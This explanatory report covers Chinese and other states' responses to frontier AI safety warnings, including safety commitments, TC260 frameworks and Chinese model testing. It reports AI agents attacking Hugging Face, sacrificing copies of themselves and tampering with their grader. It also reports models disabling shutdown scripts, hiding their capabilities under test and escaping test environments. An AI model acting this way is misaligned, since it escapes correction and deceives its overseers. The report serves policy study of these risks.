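# How China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and other states respond to AI safety warnings and use AI in competition

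## What the warnings say and what would count as a response

Since 2023, leading AI researchers and the heads of the largest Western AI companies have publicly warned that advanced AI could help people do harm on a very large scale or could escape human control. The warnings concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Some Chinese developers work at or close to that level, while Russia, Iran and North Korea mostly adapt models from elsewhere. How these governments and their companies respond to the warnings is a separate question from how they use AI against their rivals, because a government can believe AI is dangerous and still want to use it as a weapon.

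### The four dangers

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for compulsory outside tests of frontier models. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wanted the tests to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could bring on the other dangers sooner. Other developers have similar concerns. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

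Cyberattacks and weapons are cases of misuse, in which a person has the intent and the model supplies skill that the person lacks. Developers have tried to define how much help is too much. In the policy that METR quotes, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help toward a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. The rating rises to "Critical" if the model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if the model, once connected to laboratory tools, can carry out the whole process of making a biological one without a human. Anthropic set its upper threshold at substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs". The warning therefore covers governments as well as lone terrorists, and some of the governments reading it may run such programs.

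Loss of control refers to an AI system acting in ways its operators cannot correct or stop, which can happen without any user intending harm. Some of the policies in METR's comparison describe specific cases, such as a model that copies itself across servers and earns the money to run them, or one that behaves well only while its developers are monitoring it.

Warnings about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, focus on speed. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that within four years models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The warning has reached Chinese readers through a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, which summarised an Anthropic report on the subject. The summary included the report's estimate that the length of task a model can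 handle doubles about every four months, from four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours in later models. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, see empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much faster AI would then advance.

### From the 2023 statement to the incidents of 2026

The best-known warning is a one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023 that the risk of extinction from AI deserves the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The organisers wanted to show how many experts shared the concern, so that others would find it easier to voice. Chinese academics also signed, including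 Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to notes on the signatories by AI for Less Suffering.

Governments took up the subject at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. At the summit, Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test models together with their developers, as Out-Law News reported, and four large developers agreed to open their systems to testers before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 nations agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

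In those years loss of control was mostly an argument about the future. Then in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Drawing on METR's investigation of 26 August, The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed, and tried to break into the program that graded them. Nobody had asked for this, though The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* called the episode an experiment. By mid-September OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a public website, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, and Amodei acknowledged milder incidents at Anthropic.

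The Hugging Face attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. It is good evidence that agents can go beyond their instructions together but much weaker evidence of what more capable agents would do.

Also in July, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. Anthropic and OpenAI responded with statements in favour of pacing, but the Center for American Progress noted that neither company accompanied them with a formal pause.

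### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the most detailed international promises AI developers have made. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen initial signatories, including one Chinese company, Zhipu.

The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), centres on the safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. A signatory must assess risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It must set the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them, give examples, and set out in advance what it will do if a model crosses one. If no safeguard can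 bring the risk back under the threshold, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. It must also assign staff and money to the work and tell the public how it carries out the promises, except where disclosure would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the public benefit.

Under the commitments, companies should set their thresholds, the levels of risk at which a model must not be released, with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. For Zhipu, that includes the Chinese government. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise faithfully and still set different thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, with no inspector and no penalty for breaking them.

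Signatories had until the AI summit in France, in early 2025, to publish their frameworks. METR's list of December 2025 has twelve companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese. Companies outside China have also fallen short. Six of the sixteen first signatories are missing from the list, and five of those are non-Chinese, namely IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of the twelve published frameworks.

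### Amodei's call to slow the frontier

The warning that foreign governments had to answer most directly came in September 2026, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI now helps to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm does. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

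He did not ask for a halt. Pacing, in his sense, gives companies time to make models safe and gives outsiders time to confirm it. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, to check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
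3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The third step has a condition. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei as wanting to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", to leave room for caution. He therefore backs limits on chip sales to China, and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Coordination with Beijing would progress through four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, which he thinks is unlikely. In the same essay, then, Amodei invites China to cooperate and sets out a plan to keep it behind. A Chinese refusal could mean that Beijing doubts the danger, or only that it dislikes the offer.

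On this point, The New Indian Express cites a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models the race as a game between two players. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard rushes to catch up. According to the newspaper's account, this rush ends in the model when the laggard raises its own estimate of the harm a catastrophe would cause, but cutting its chip supply does not end it. If that holds outside the model, which is very uncertain, sharing incident data with Beijing would do more than export controls to end such a rush. The newspaper also doubts that anyone could enforce a limit on the speed of AI development. The 1963 test ban covered only the nuclear tests that others could detect from a distance, whereas a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

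Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the essay. Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should not police itself and that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down* that President Trump refused to risk the American lead. Beijing dismissed the calls to slow down but issued its own warnings, according to Rao (2026) in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

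Amodei (2026) reported in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had begun work with embedded evaluators. He also proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, in part because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### Five kinds of evidence

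Much of the record, Western and otherwise, is talk. It makes sense to sort responses by how hard they are to fake, from weak to strong:

1. Statements. A speech or a signature shows awareness and costs almost nothing. The New Indian Express made this complaint about the three company heads who endorsed Amodei within a weekend without naming a rate of progress.
2. Published policies. A law or a safety framework gives outsiders a text against which to check conduct. Authors can still write for effect: the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accuses Anthropic of having written one framework to satisfy a Californian law and another that it means.
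3. Published test results. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, and results that embarrass the developer carry the most weight. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that its o1-preview model had reached "medium" risk for help with biological threats. A clean result proves little unless the testers tried hard to draw out what the model can do, and METR found that intention in only seven of twelve policies.
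4. Outside evaluation. Its value depends on access and on who employs the evaluator. Bank examiners work for the regulator, whereas an AI company invites and contracts its own evaluators. By thezvi's account the companies have so far given them less than the employee-like access they promised.
5. Restraint that costs the developer something, such as a delayed release or lost revenue. A developer that did not believe in the danger would have little reason to pay.

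Even apparent restraint needs careful interpretation. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission, but this is a company's claim about itself. Restraint can also be involuntary or commercially motivated. A laboratory that trains a smaller model because it cannot buy chips, or keeps its best model private to sell access to it, is not necessarily holding back for safety.

The same scale applies to governments. It runs from a minister's speech at the bottom to a decision to give up or delay a system that the army wants.

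### What the sources cannot show

Most public knowledge of how states misuse AI comes from threat reports, in which AI or security companies describe the misuse they have detected. Amodei links to a September 2026 report from Anthropic when he warns of cyberattacks and bioterrorism. An AI company can observe only its own service, so it can't detect hackers who download a model with open weights (the trained parameters, free for anyone to run or alter) and use it on their own machines. A country with good models of its own may therefore look more innocent in American threat reports than one whose hackers depend on American chatbots. A rise in the number of reported cases may also reflect better detection. The term "state-linked group" means that investigators believe, with varying confidence, that a government is behind the hackers. Anthropic also campaigns for tighter controls on China, which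 is a reason to look for a second source but doesn't make its findings wrong.

State media pose the opposite problem, because they have reason to exaggerate. When a state news agency announces that a new drone or missile finds its targets with AI, outsiders can rarely check the claim. Film of a launch shows that the weapon flies, but not what the software did or whether an operator was steering.

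Silence is even harder to interpret, because researchers in a closed country may have nowhere to publish their worries and officials may discuss accidents in secret. If North Korea has published no safety policy, that neither proves indifference nor suggests hidden concern.

### Who can train a frontier model

Computing power limits what each state could do about the warnings. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece whose figures are best taken as rough, puts the United States at about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China at 15 percent and the European Union at about 5 percent. That leaves about 5 percent for all other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. So of these four US rivals, only China can plausibly train frontier models or slow their development by holding back. The other three mainly adapt foreign models, often open-weight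 ones, and could show restraint in how they use AI, especially in weapons and cyberattacks.

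## China's government: safety frameworks and a refusal to slow down

China's government often writes about the dangers of frontier AI. Every September since 2024, a Chinese standards committee has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, with more detail each time on loss of control. Yet on 14 September 2026, the day the third version came out, China's foreign ministry responded to American calls for a slowdown by complaining about "fearmongering".

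### Who writes the framework

The committee, known as TC260, writes many of China's technical standards for AI and works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the CAC as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The national computer emergency response centre co-published the 2025 version, and that version's acknowledgments list Alibaba, Huawei, universities and research laboratories. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the CAC again guided the work in 2026, and its data and technology centre helped with the drafting. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, counts 26 research institutes, universities and companies among the drafters.

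The safety frameworks are guidance. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng calls version 3.0 a non-mandatory benchmark that regulators may follow. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. They point out that within four months TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to implement version 1.0, and that some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025. Those standards deal with content, though, and a clause on runaway AI might take longer to become binding.

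### From a future scenario to reported incidents

Version 1.0 treated loss of control as speculative. Its drafters could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In 2025 they added that such a system might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. They also adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked to threats to human survival. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new version a "major leap" because its main aim was to keep the technology under human control, according to China Daily.

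TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes incidents that have already happened. It cites industry reports of models that refused to shut down and disabled the shutdown script. Other models noticed that they were being tested and hid what they could do or had done. Still others, trying to raise their test scores, broke out of isolation and into real outside systems. This last case closely resembles the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July, though the passage names no company. The framework also does not mention Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that, according to The Straits Times, got past the barriers of a British test environment in August.

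In the preface they write that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn and optimise on their own and recursively improve themselves. They call for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. This comes close to the premise of Amodei's essay, published two days earlier, but they don't conclude that anyone should slow down. In their chapter on principles, they make promoting AI innovation the first priority and also ask for research into common rules against catastrophic risks.

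### Open weights, weapons and emergency stops

The Chinese government has generally supported open-weight models, and Sheehan and Singer regard version 2.0 as its first authoritative discussion of the risks these models pose. The drafters feared that flaws in a published model would spread to every product built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train malicious versions. The only remedy they proposed was more assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

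Version 3.0 compares the weaknesses of open and closed models. Others can remove the safeguards from an open model, and nobody can fix every copy. The developer of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, and outsiders can hardly audit them or users adjust them. The comparison suits a government that wants open models to spread. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports. New export controls on AI followed in the autumn, but they do not mean the end of open weights, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore.

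Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that the first version already contained a warning about weapons. The second was more specific. Its drafters feared that extremists could learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons through AI systems that look up documents while answering, so they advised developers to keep sensitive material from those fields out of the training data. OhmyNews reads version 3.0 as covering all the catastrophic risks in the American debate.

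Other parts of the government have shown less interest in the subject. According to AI Safety in China, the country's white paper on arms control mentions combining AI with dual-use chemicals but does not mention other weapons-related misuse or cyber misuse of AI.

The 2025 framework proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and called for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages. In the same month, TC260 issued a separate guideline that sets out procedures and responsibilities for responding to AI emergencies, but AI Safety in China found that it only briefly mentions frontier risks. Version 3.0 calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to work as one system. However, shutdown controls may fail if a model tampers with them, and Version 3.0 itself describes models that disabled their shutdown scripts.

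In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the policy analyst Kendra Schaefer discusses how a major security incident could change Beijing's view of open-weight releases. She suggests, based on the government's handling of Covid-19, that it would close itself off rather than share what had happened.

### New guidance for agents

Version 3.0 differs most from earlier versions in how it treats agents. It gives them their own risk category, which covers stolen or excessive permissions, misread goals, hijacked tools and corrupted memory. It also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may on its own form the intention to attack a computer system, which in a severe case could cause large-scale cyber incidents without warning. Robots have a separate category, which includes the concern that a fault in one machine could spread through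 a whole swarm.

An appendix describes how to manage an agent from deployment to shutdown. Each agent receives a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, a human approves its high-risk actions, and at the end the operator withdraws its credentials and stops any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to personnel management, from hiring to departure. The scheme would help a company trace and limit an ordinary agent, but it offers less protection against one that takes permissions nobody gave it, as the drafters say some models have done.

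In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued separate guidelines on agents. Under these, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The Straits Times describes them as requirements, but *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, calls them a policy document, so their legal force is probably limited.

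Brian Tse of Concordia AI, quoted in Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, says China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which would be the first of its kind in the world. It is uncertain how much the standard will cover loss of control. An earlier report on standards for agents dealt mostly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, though it also included limits on autonomy and ways for humans to intervene, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

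### What the binding rules test

Older rules already require Chinese AI companies to follow two main procedures. In algorithm filing, a company registers details of its algorithm with the CAC. In a security assessment, it examines its service for risks and submits the results. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require both for services that are open to the Chinese public and could sway opinion or mobilise people. They do not cover models used only for a company's own research, although such models could also escape or start improving themselves.

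Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote the measures and worked through the first approvals, which were essentially licences. Approval has since become more like registration, he says, but companies must still run and submit a battery of tests, with the overwhelming majority of the time spent on political and social content.

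Beijing has already slowed its AI industry once, mostly over what chatbots might say. Its rules focus far less on what a model might help someone do, or might do by itself. China's first national standards on AI security likewise address current harms, not frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. A new clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law added no duties for developers. A model could therefore pass the political tests and still be good at breaking into computers. AI Safety in China reports that a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

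Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, admitted some of the gaps in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), saying that China still lacks routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's guardrails. State radio published this three days after the release of version 3.0, and an admission in state media deserves more weight than the praise around it.

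A general AI law could fill the gaps, but China is not close to passing one. AI Safety in China thought the country's 2025 legislative plans suggested no hurry. In August 2026, a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting only that China was accelerating its research into broader legislation.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to Britain's AI Safety Institute and its American equivalent. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that it is a coalition of existing AI institutions, not a new agency. This spared the government from having to pick a winner among them. CnAISDA's leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao,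 China's only Turing Award winner; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

The association has little formal power. In mid-2025 it mainly represented China in international talks, including those with foreign safety institutes, and also advised the government. Singer and colleagues saw no sign that it was set up to test models independently. The association's leaders say the government supports it. Singer and colleagues find this credible, but the exact relationship is unclear.

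The association's role beyond representing China abroad depends on how much its members' advice counts in Beijing. Singer and colleagues stress that it gives a formal platform to people who already had strong government connections. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, expects the association to lose even its foreign role to a world AI organisation that China has proposed, while the CAC and TC260 remain in charge of domestic rules. Version 3.0 offers some support for this prediction because it names the world organisation as a platform for international cooperation.

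Other bodies do most of the testing. A new AI safety group held its first meeting in March 2026 under Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who asked it to anticipate frontier risks. According to AI Safety in China, the group's vice-chairs come from the computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the police ministry, a national centre for evaluating security and another state-affiliated think tank. These bodies have the technical staff that the association seems to lack. Some also have policing and state security duties, so foreign testers may find them harder to work with.

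### September 2026

Outlook India reports that on 1 September, before Amodei published his essay, senior CAC official Wang Lihong called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass their test environments and attack real systems.

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, followed on 13 September with an essay in a government outlet. According to Rao, he listed six principal risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime. He also wrote that two American models with strong hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security in all areas. The essay appeared one day after Amodei's, probably too soon to be a reply. In the passage on hacking, Chen warned about American models that threaten China, whereas Wang had warned about models that escape from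 their developers.

State newspapers answered Amodei directly. The Global Times accused him of following a "Cold War playbook" to hold back Chinese AI. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China Daily saw a "coordinated play" by Amodei, Altman and Musk to preserve American dominance, and remarked that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt AI governance and serve nobody.

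A day later, Guo sounded quite different. In ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), he says that AI is developing at "incredible speed" and that countries must promptly strengthen safeguards to keep it from getting out of control. He also says that no single country or company can solve the problem, and that the United Nations should have the main role. So he agreed that there was a danger, but objected to American companies and their government deciding what to do about it.

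Beijing has grounds for that objection, given Amodei's condition that the democracies keep their lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. On those terms, China would have to accept staying behind permanently, by an unknown margin. Schaefer argues that China takes the risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, some Chinese experts also ask why the United States leads the conversation on safety when it has no basic federal rules for AI.

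However, if China's government objected only to the terms, it could have proposed others. Neither of Guo's reported statements offers to slow down on an equal footing. China also hasn't proposed permanent monitors inside its own AI companies, though its standards allow developers to hire outside assessors. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese developers need to speed up until they can "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. Later in September, Xi and President Trump agreed to hold talks on AI safety, but not on a slowdown.

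### Concern, regime security or diplomacy

There is evidence for three explanations of why Chinese officials talk about AI safety. They may fear the technology itself, they may fear what it could do to the Communist Party's hold on power, or they may want to gain an advantage over the United States.

There was evidence that China's government was really concerned about AI safety well before the quarrel with Amodei. In July 2024 the Party called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", a move that Sheehan (2024) considered potentially significant in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. The framework also seems to be meant mainly for readers in China. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the UN General Assembly, where China presented a vaguer plan for spreading AI through the economy.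 The framework also includes risk grades for Chinese regulators to adapt, which it would hardly need if it were written only to impress foreigners.

It is less clear how deep the concern goes. AI Safety in China reports that before the incidents of July 2026, a state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* (May 2026), Sheehan judged that safety had risen on Beijing's agenda but that the leaders had not made up their minds. In July, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many such remarks by officials and experts. MIRI is an American institute that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, so it has reason to look for hopeful signs, and remarks can't show what Beijing would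 give up for safety.

The binding rules fit the second reading, regime security, better. Most of the testing covers political content, and regulators accepted months of delay over these rules in 2023. Chen includes regime security among his six risks, and version 3.0 lists "cognitive warfare" and threats to the state's ideological security alongside runaway models.

This reading is still compatible with real concern about loss of control. An AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's, as Sheehan and Singer put it, which gives the Party its own reason to fear that outcome. But regime security helps explain why Chinese regulators have made binding rules for chatbots' political answers and issued only guidance on loss of control.

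The argument that China's AI safety framework serves diplomatic aims rests on details that have little to do with safety engineering. TC260 drafted version 1.0 partly to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and supplied an English text, reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). Version 3.0 classes export controls by "individual countries" as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. According to OhmyNews, an appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and the right not to be forced to take sides. Critics in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* expect Beijing to use safety talks as cover for complaints about export controls.

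TC260 released version 3.0 days before Xi's visit to Washington. The timing also looks like diplomacy, but TC260 had released both earlier versions at the same September event. The pages on agents' credentials and leftover processes are useful mainly to people who run agents, so diplomacy doesn't explain them, though it can explain the clauses on export controls and sovereignty.

The concern therefore seems genuine, but so far it has ranked below political control and economic growth. Almost everything the government has done about loss of control consists of statements and published policies, and its one costly delay was mostly about content. A harder test will come when a Chinese developer has a model that hacks as well as Mythos, and regulators have to decide whether to hold it back even if it passes every political test. A co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu has promised such a model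 before the end of 2026, while an American think tank expects one in February 2027, according to ChinaTalk. Sheehan thinks Beijing is set up to deal with it about as smoothly as any country could.

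## Chinese AI companies: what they promise and what they test

China has no binding rules on loss of control over AI, so precautions depend largely on what its AI companies do voluntarily. In December 2024, seventeen of them promised to look for severe risks in their models. Chinese developers have published very few safety results, but in the autumn of 2026 several began to weaken the hacking abilities of their new models.

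### The commitments of December 2024

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the AI Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that the same ministry guides, led the work, as Singer reported in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, and for sixteen of them this was the first promise of its kind. The exception was evidently Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which had already signed the Seoul Commitments. The Seoul organisers had also approached other Chinese companies, so Singer does not take those companies' absence as proof that they lacked interest.

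He finds the two texts very similar, with identical wording in places, and believes that Seoul directly inspired the Chinese version.

| Subject | Alliance commitments (December 2024) | Seoul Commitments (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to find severe threats | Red-teaming, plus risk assessments before release |
| Transparency | Information for governments and the public on a model's abilities, limits and risks | Similar, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially secret details |
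| Organisation | Internal structures to keep frontier systems secure | Staff and money for safety work |
| Research and public benefit | Research on the risks of large models, and use of frontier models on global problems | Similar |
| Data and infrastructure | Comprehensive security requirements | Less comprehensive |
| Open-source projects | Appropriate safety measures | No specific line |
| Red lines | None | Thresholds for intolerable risk, and steps to take if a model reaches one |

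The missing red lines matter most, because a company that signed only the Chinese text could discover that its model gives substantial help with a weapon, disclose this, and publish the model anyway without clearly breaking its commitments. Singer suggests that the Chinese government found red lines too restrictive because it wanted AI to lift the economy and was still worried about the damage from its Covid-era crackdown on technology companies. The Chinese text also covers open-source projects, which the Seoul commitments leave out and which matter more in China, where many of the best models have open weights, though each company decides which measures are "appropriate".

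The ministry's backing gives the promises more weight than a private pledge would have. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the Alliance wrote recommendations and a pledge of self-discipline, and Chinese regulators later used this work as the basis for their rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Singer thought the safety commitments might also become the basis for rules. Two years later, the closest China has come is a mandatory standard for agents, which it has begun to draft. In February 2026, the Alliance collected signatures from thirteen companies on a further set of commitments on the safety of agents, according to AI Safety in China.

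### Red lines from Shanghai

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which proposes the kind of thresholds that the Alliance left out. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may release green-zone models with routine monitoring. They should add safeguards to yellow-zone models and control who gets access, and they should suspend development or release of red-zone models. To place a model, evaluators consider where it will run, who or what might cause harm (such as a criminal or the model itself), and which of the model's abilities would make that harm possible.

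The laboratory then tried this out on about 20 Chinese and Western models and wrote up the results in roughly 100 pages, according to Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The tests covered help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, as well as persuasion, deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research, and collusion between agents. No model reached a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models reached the yellow line for deception or self-replication, and most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The laboratory could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

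Clark noticed that the concerns and results closely matched those of Western researchers, despite the different political systems. The green ratings for hacking are out of date because the models of 2026 are much better at it. The framework is also not binding, and companies have not promised to stop if the laboratory puts their models in the red zone.

### CAICT's anonymous results

CAICT, which announced the Alliance commitments, also tests models. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and recruits companies through the Alliance. ChinAI (2025), a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, compared three Chinese safety benchmarks and found that CAICT's was by far the most regularly updated. In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tried various attacks on seven language models and nine models that also handle images. It did not say which company earned which score.

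In July 2025 CAICT published safety test results for fifteen code-writing models (described in ChinAI, 2026). Nine were from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model as a "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. It anonymises most of its results, so a business choosing between these models would learn that some are risky but often not which ones. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also spares them the embarrassment that might push them to fix the problem.

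Some of CAICT's findings about what Chinese models write are nonetheless unflattering. One reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to provoke it as when they didn't. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, 6 percent of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT labelled a new type of "content security risk".

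In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark, which added tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as tests for agents and for sectors such as energy and finance. The first results of the year covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. AI Safety in China noted that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list, and that it was unclear when CAICT would run the rest.

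Companies choose whether to register for these tests. The law professor Zhang Linghan said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that Chinese rules on frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

### Grades from an independent panel

The best-known comparison of Chinese and Western developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used model documentation, research papers, benchmark results and a survey of the companies, and grouped the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng from China, graded each company in each domain against an absolute standard. Each expert decided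 how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F |
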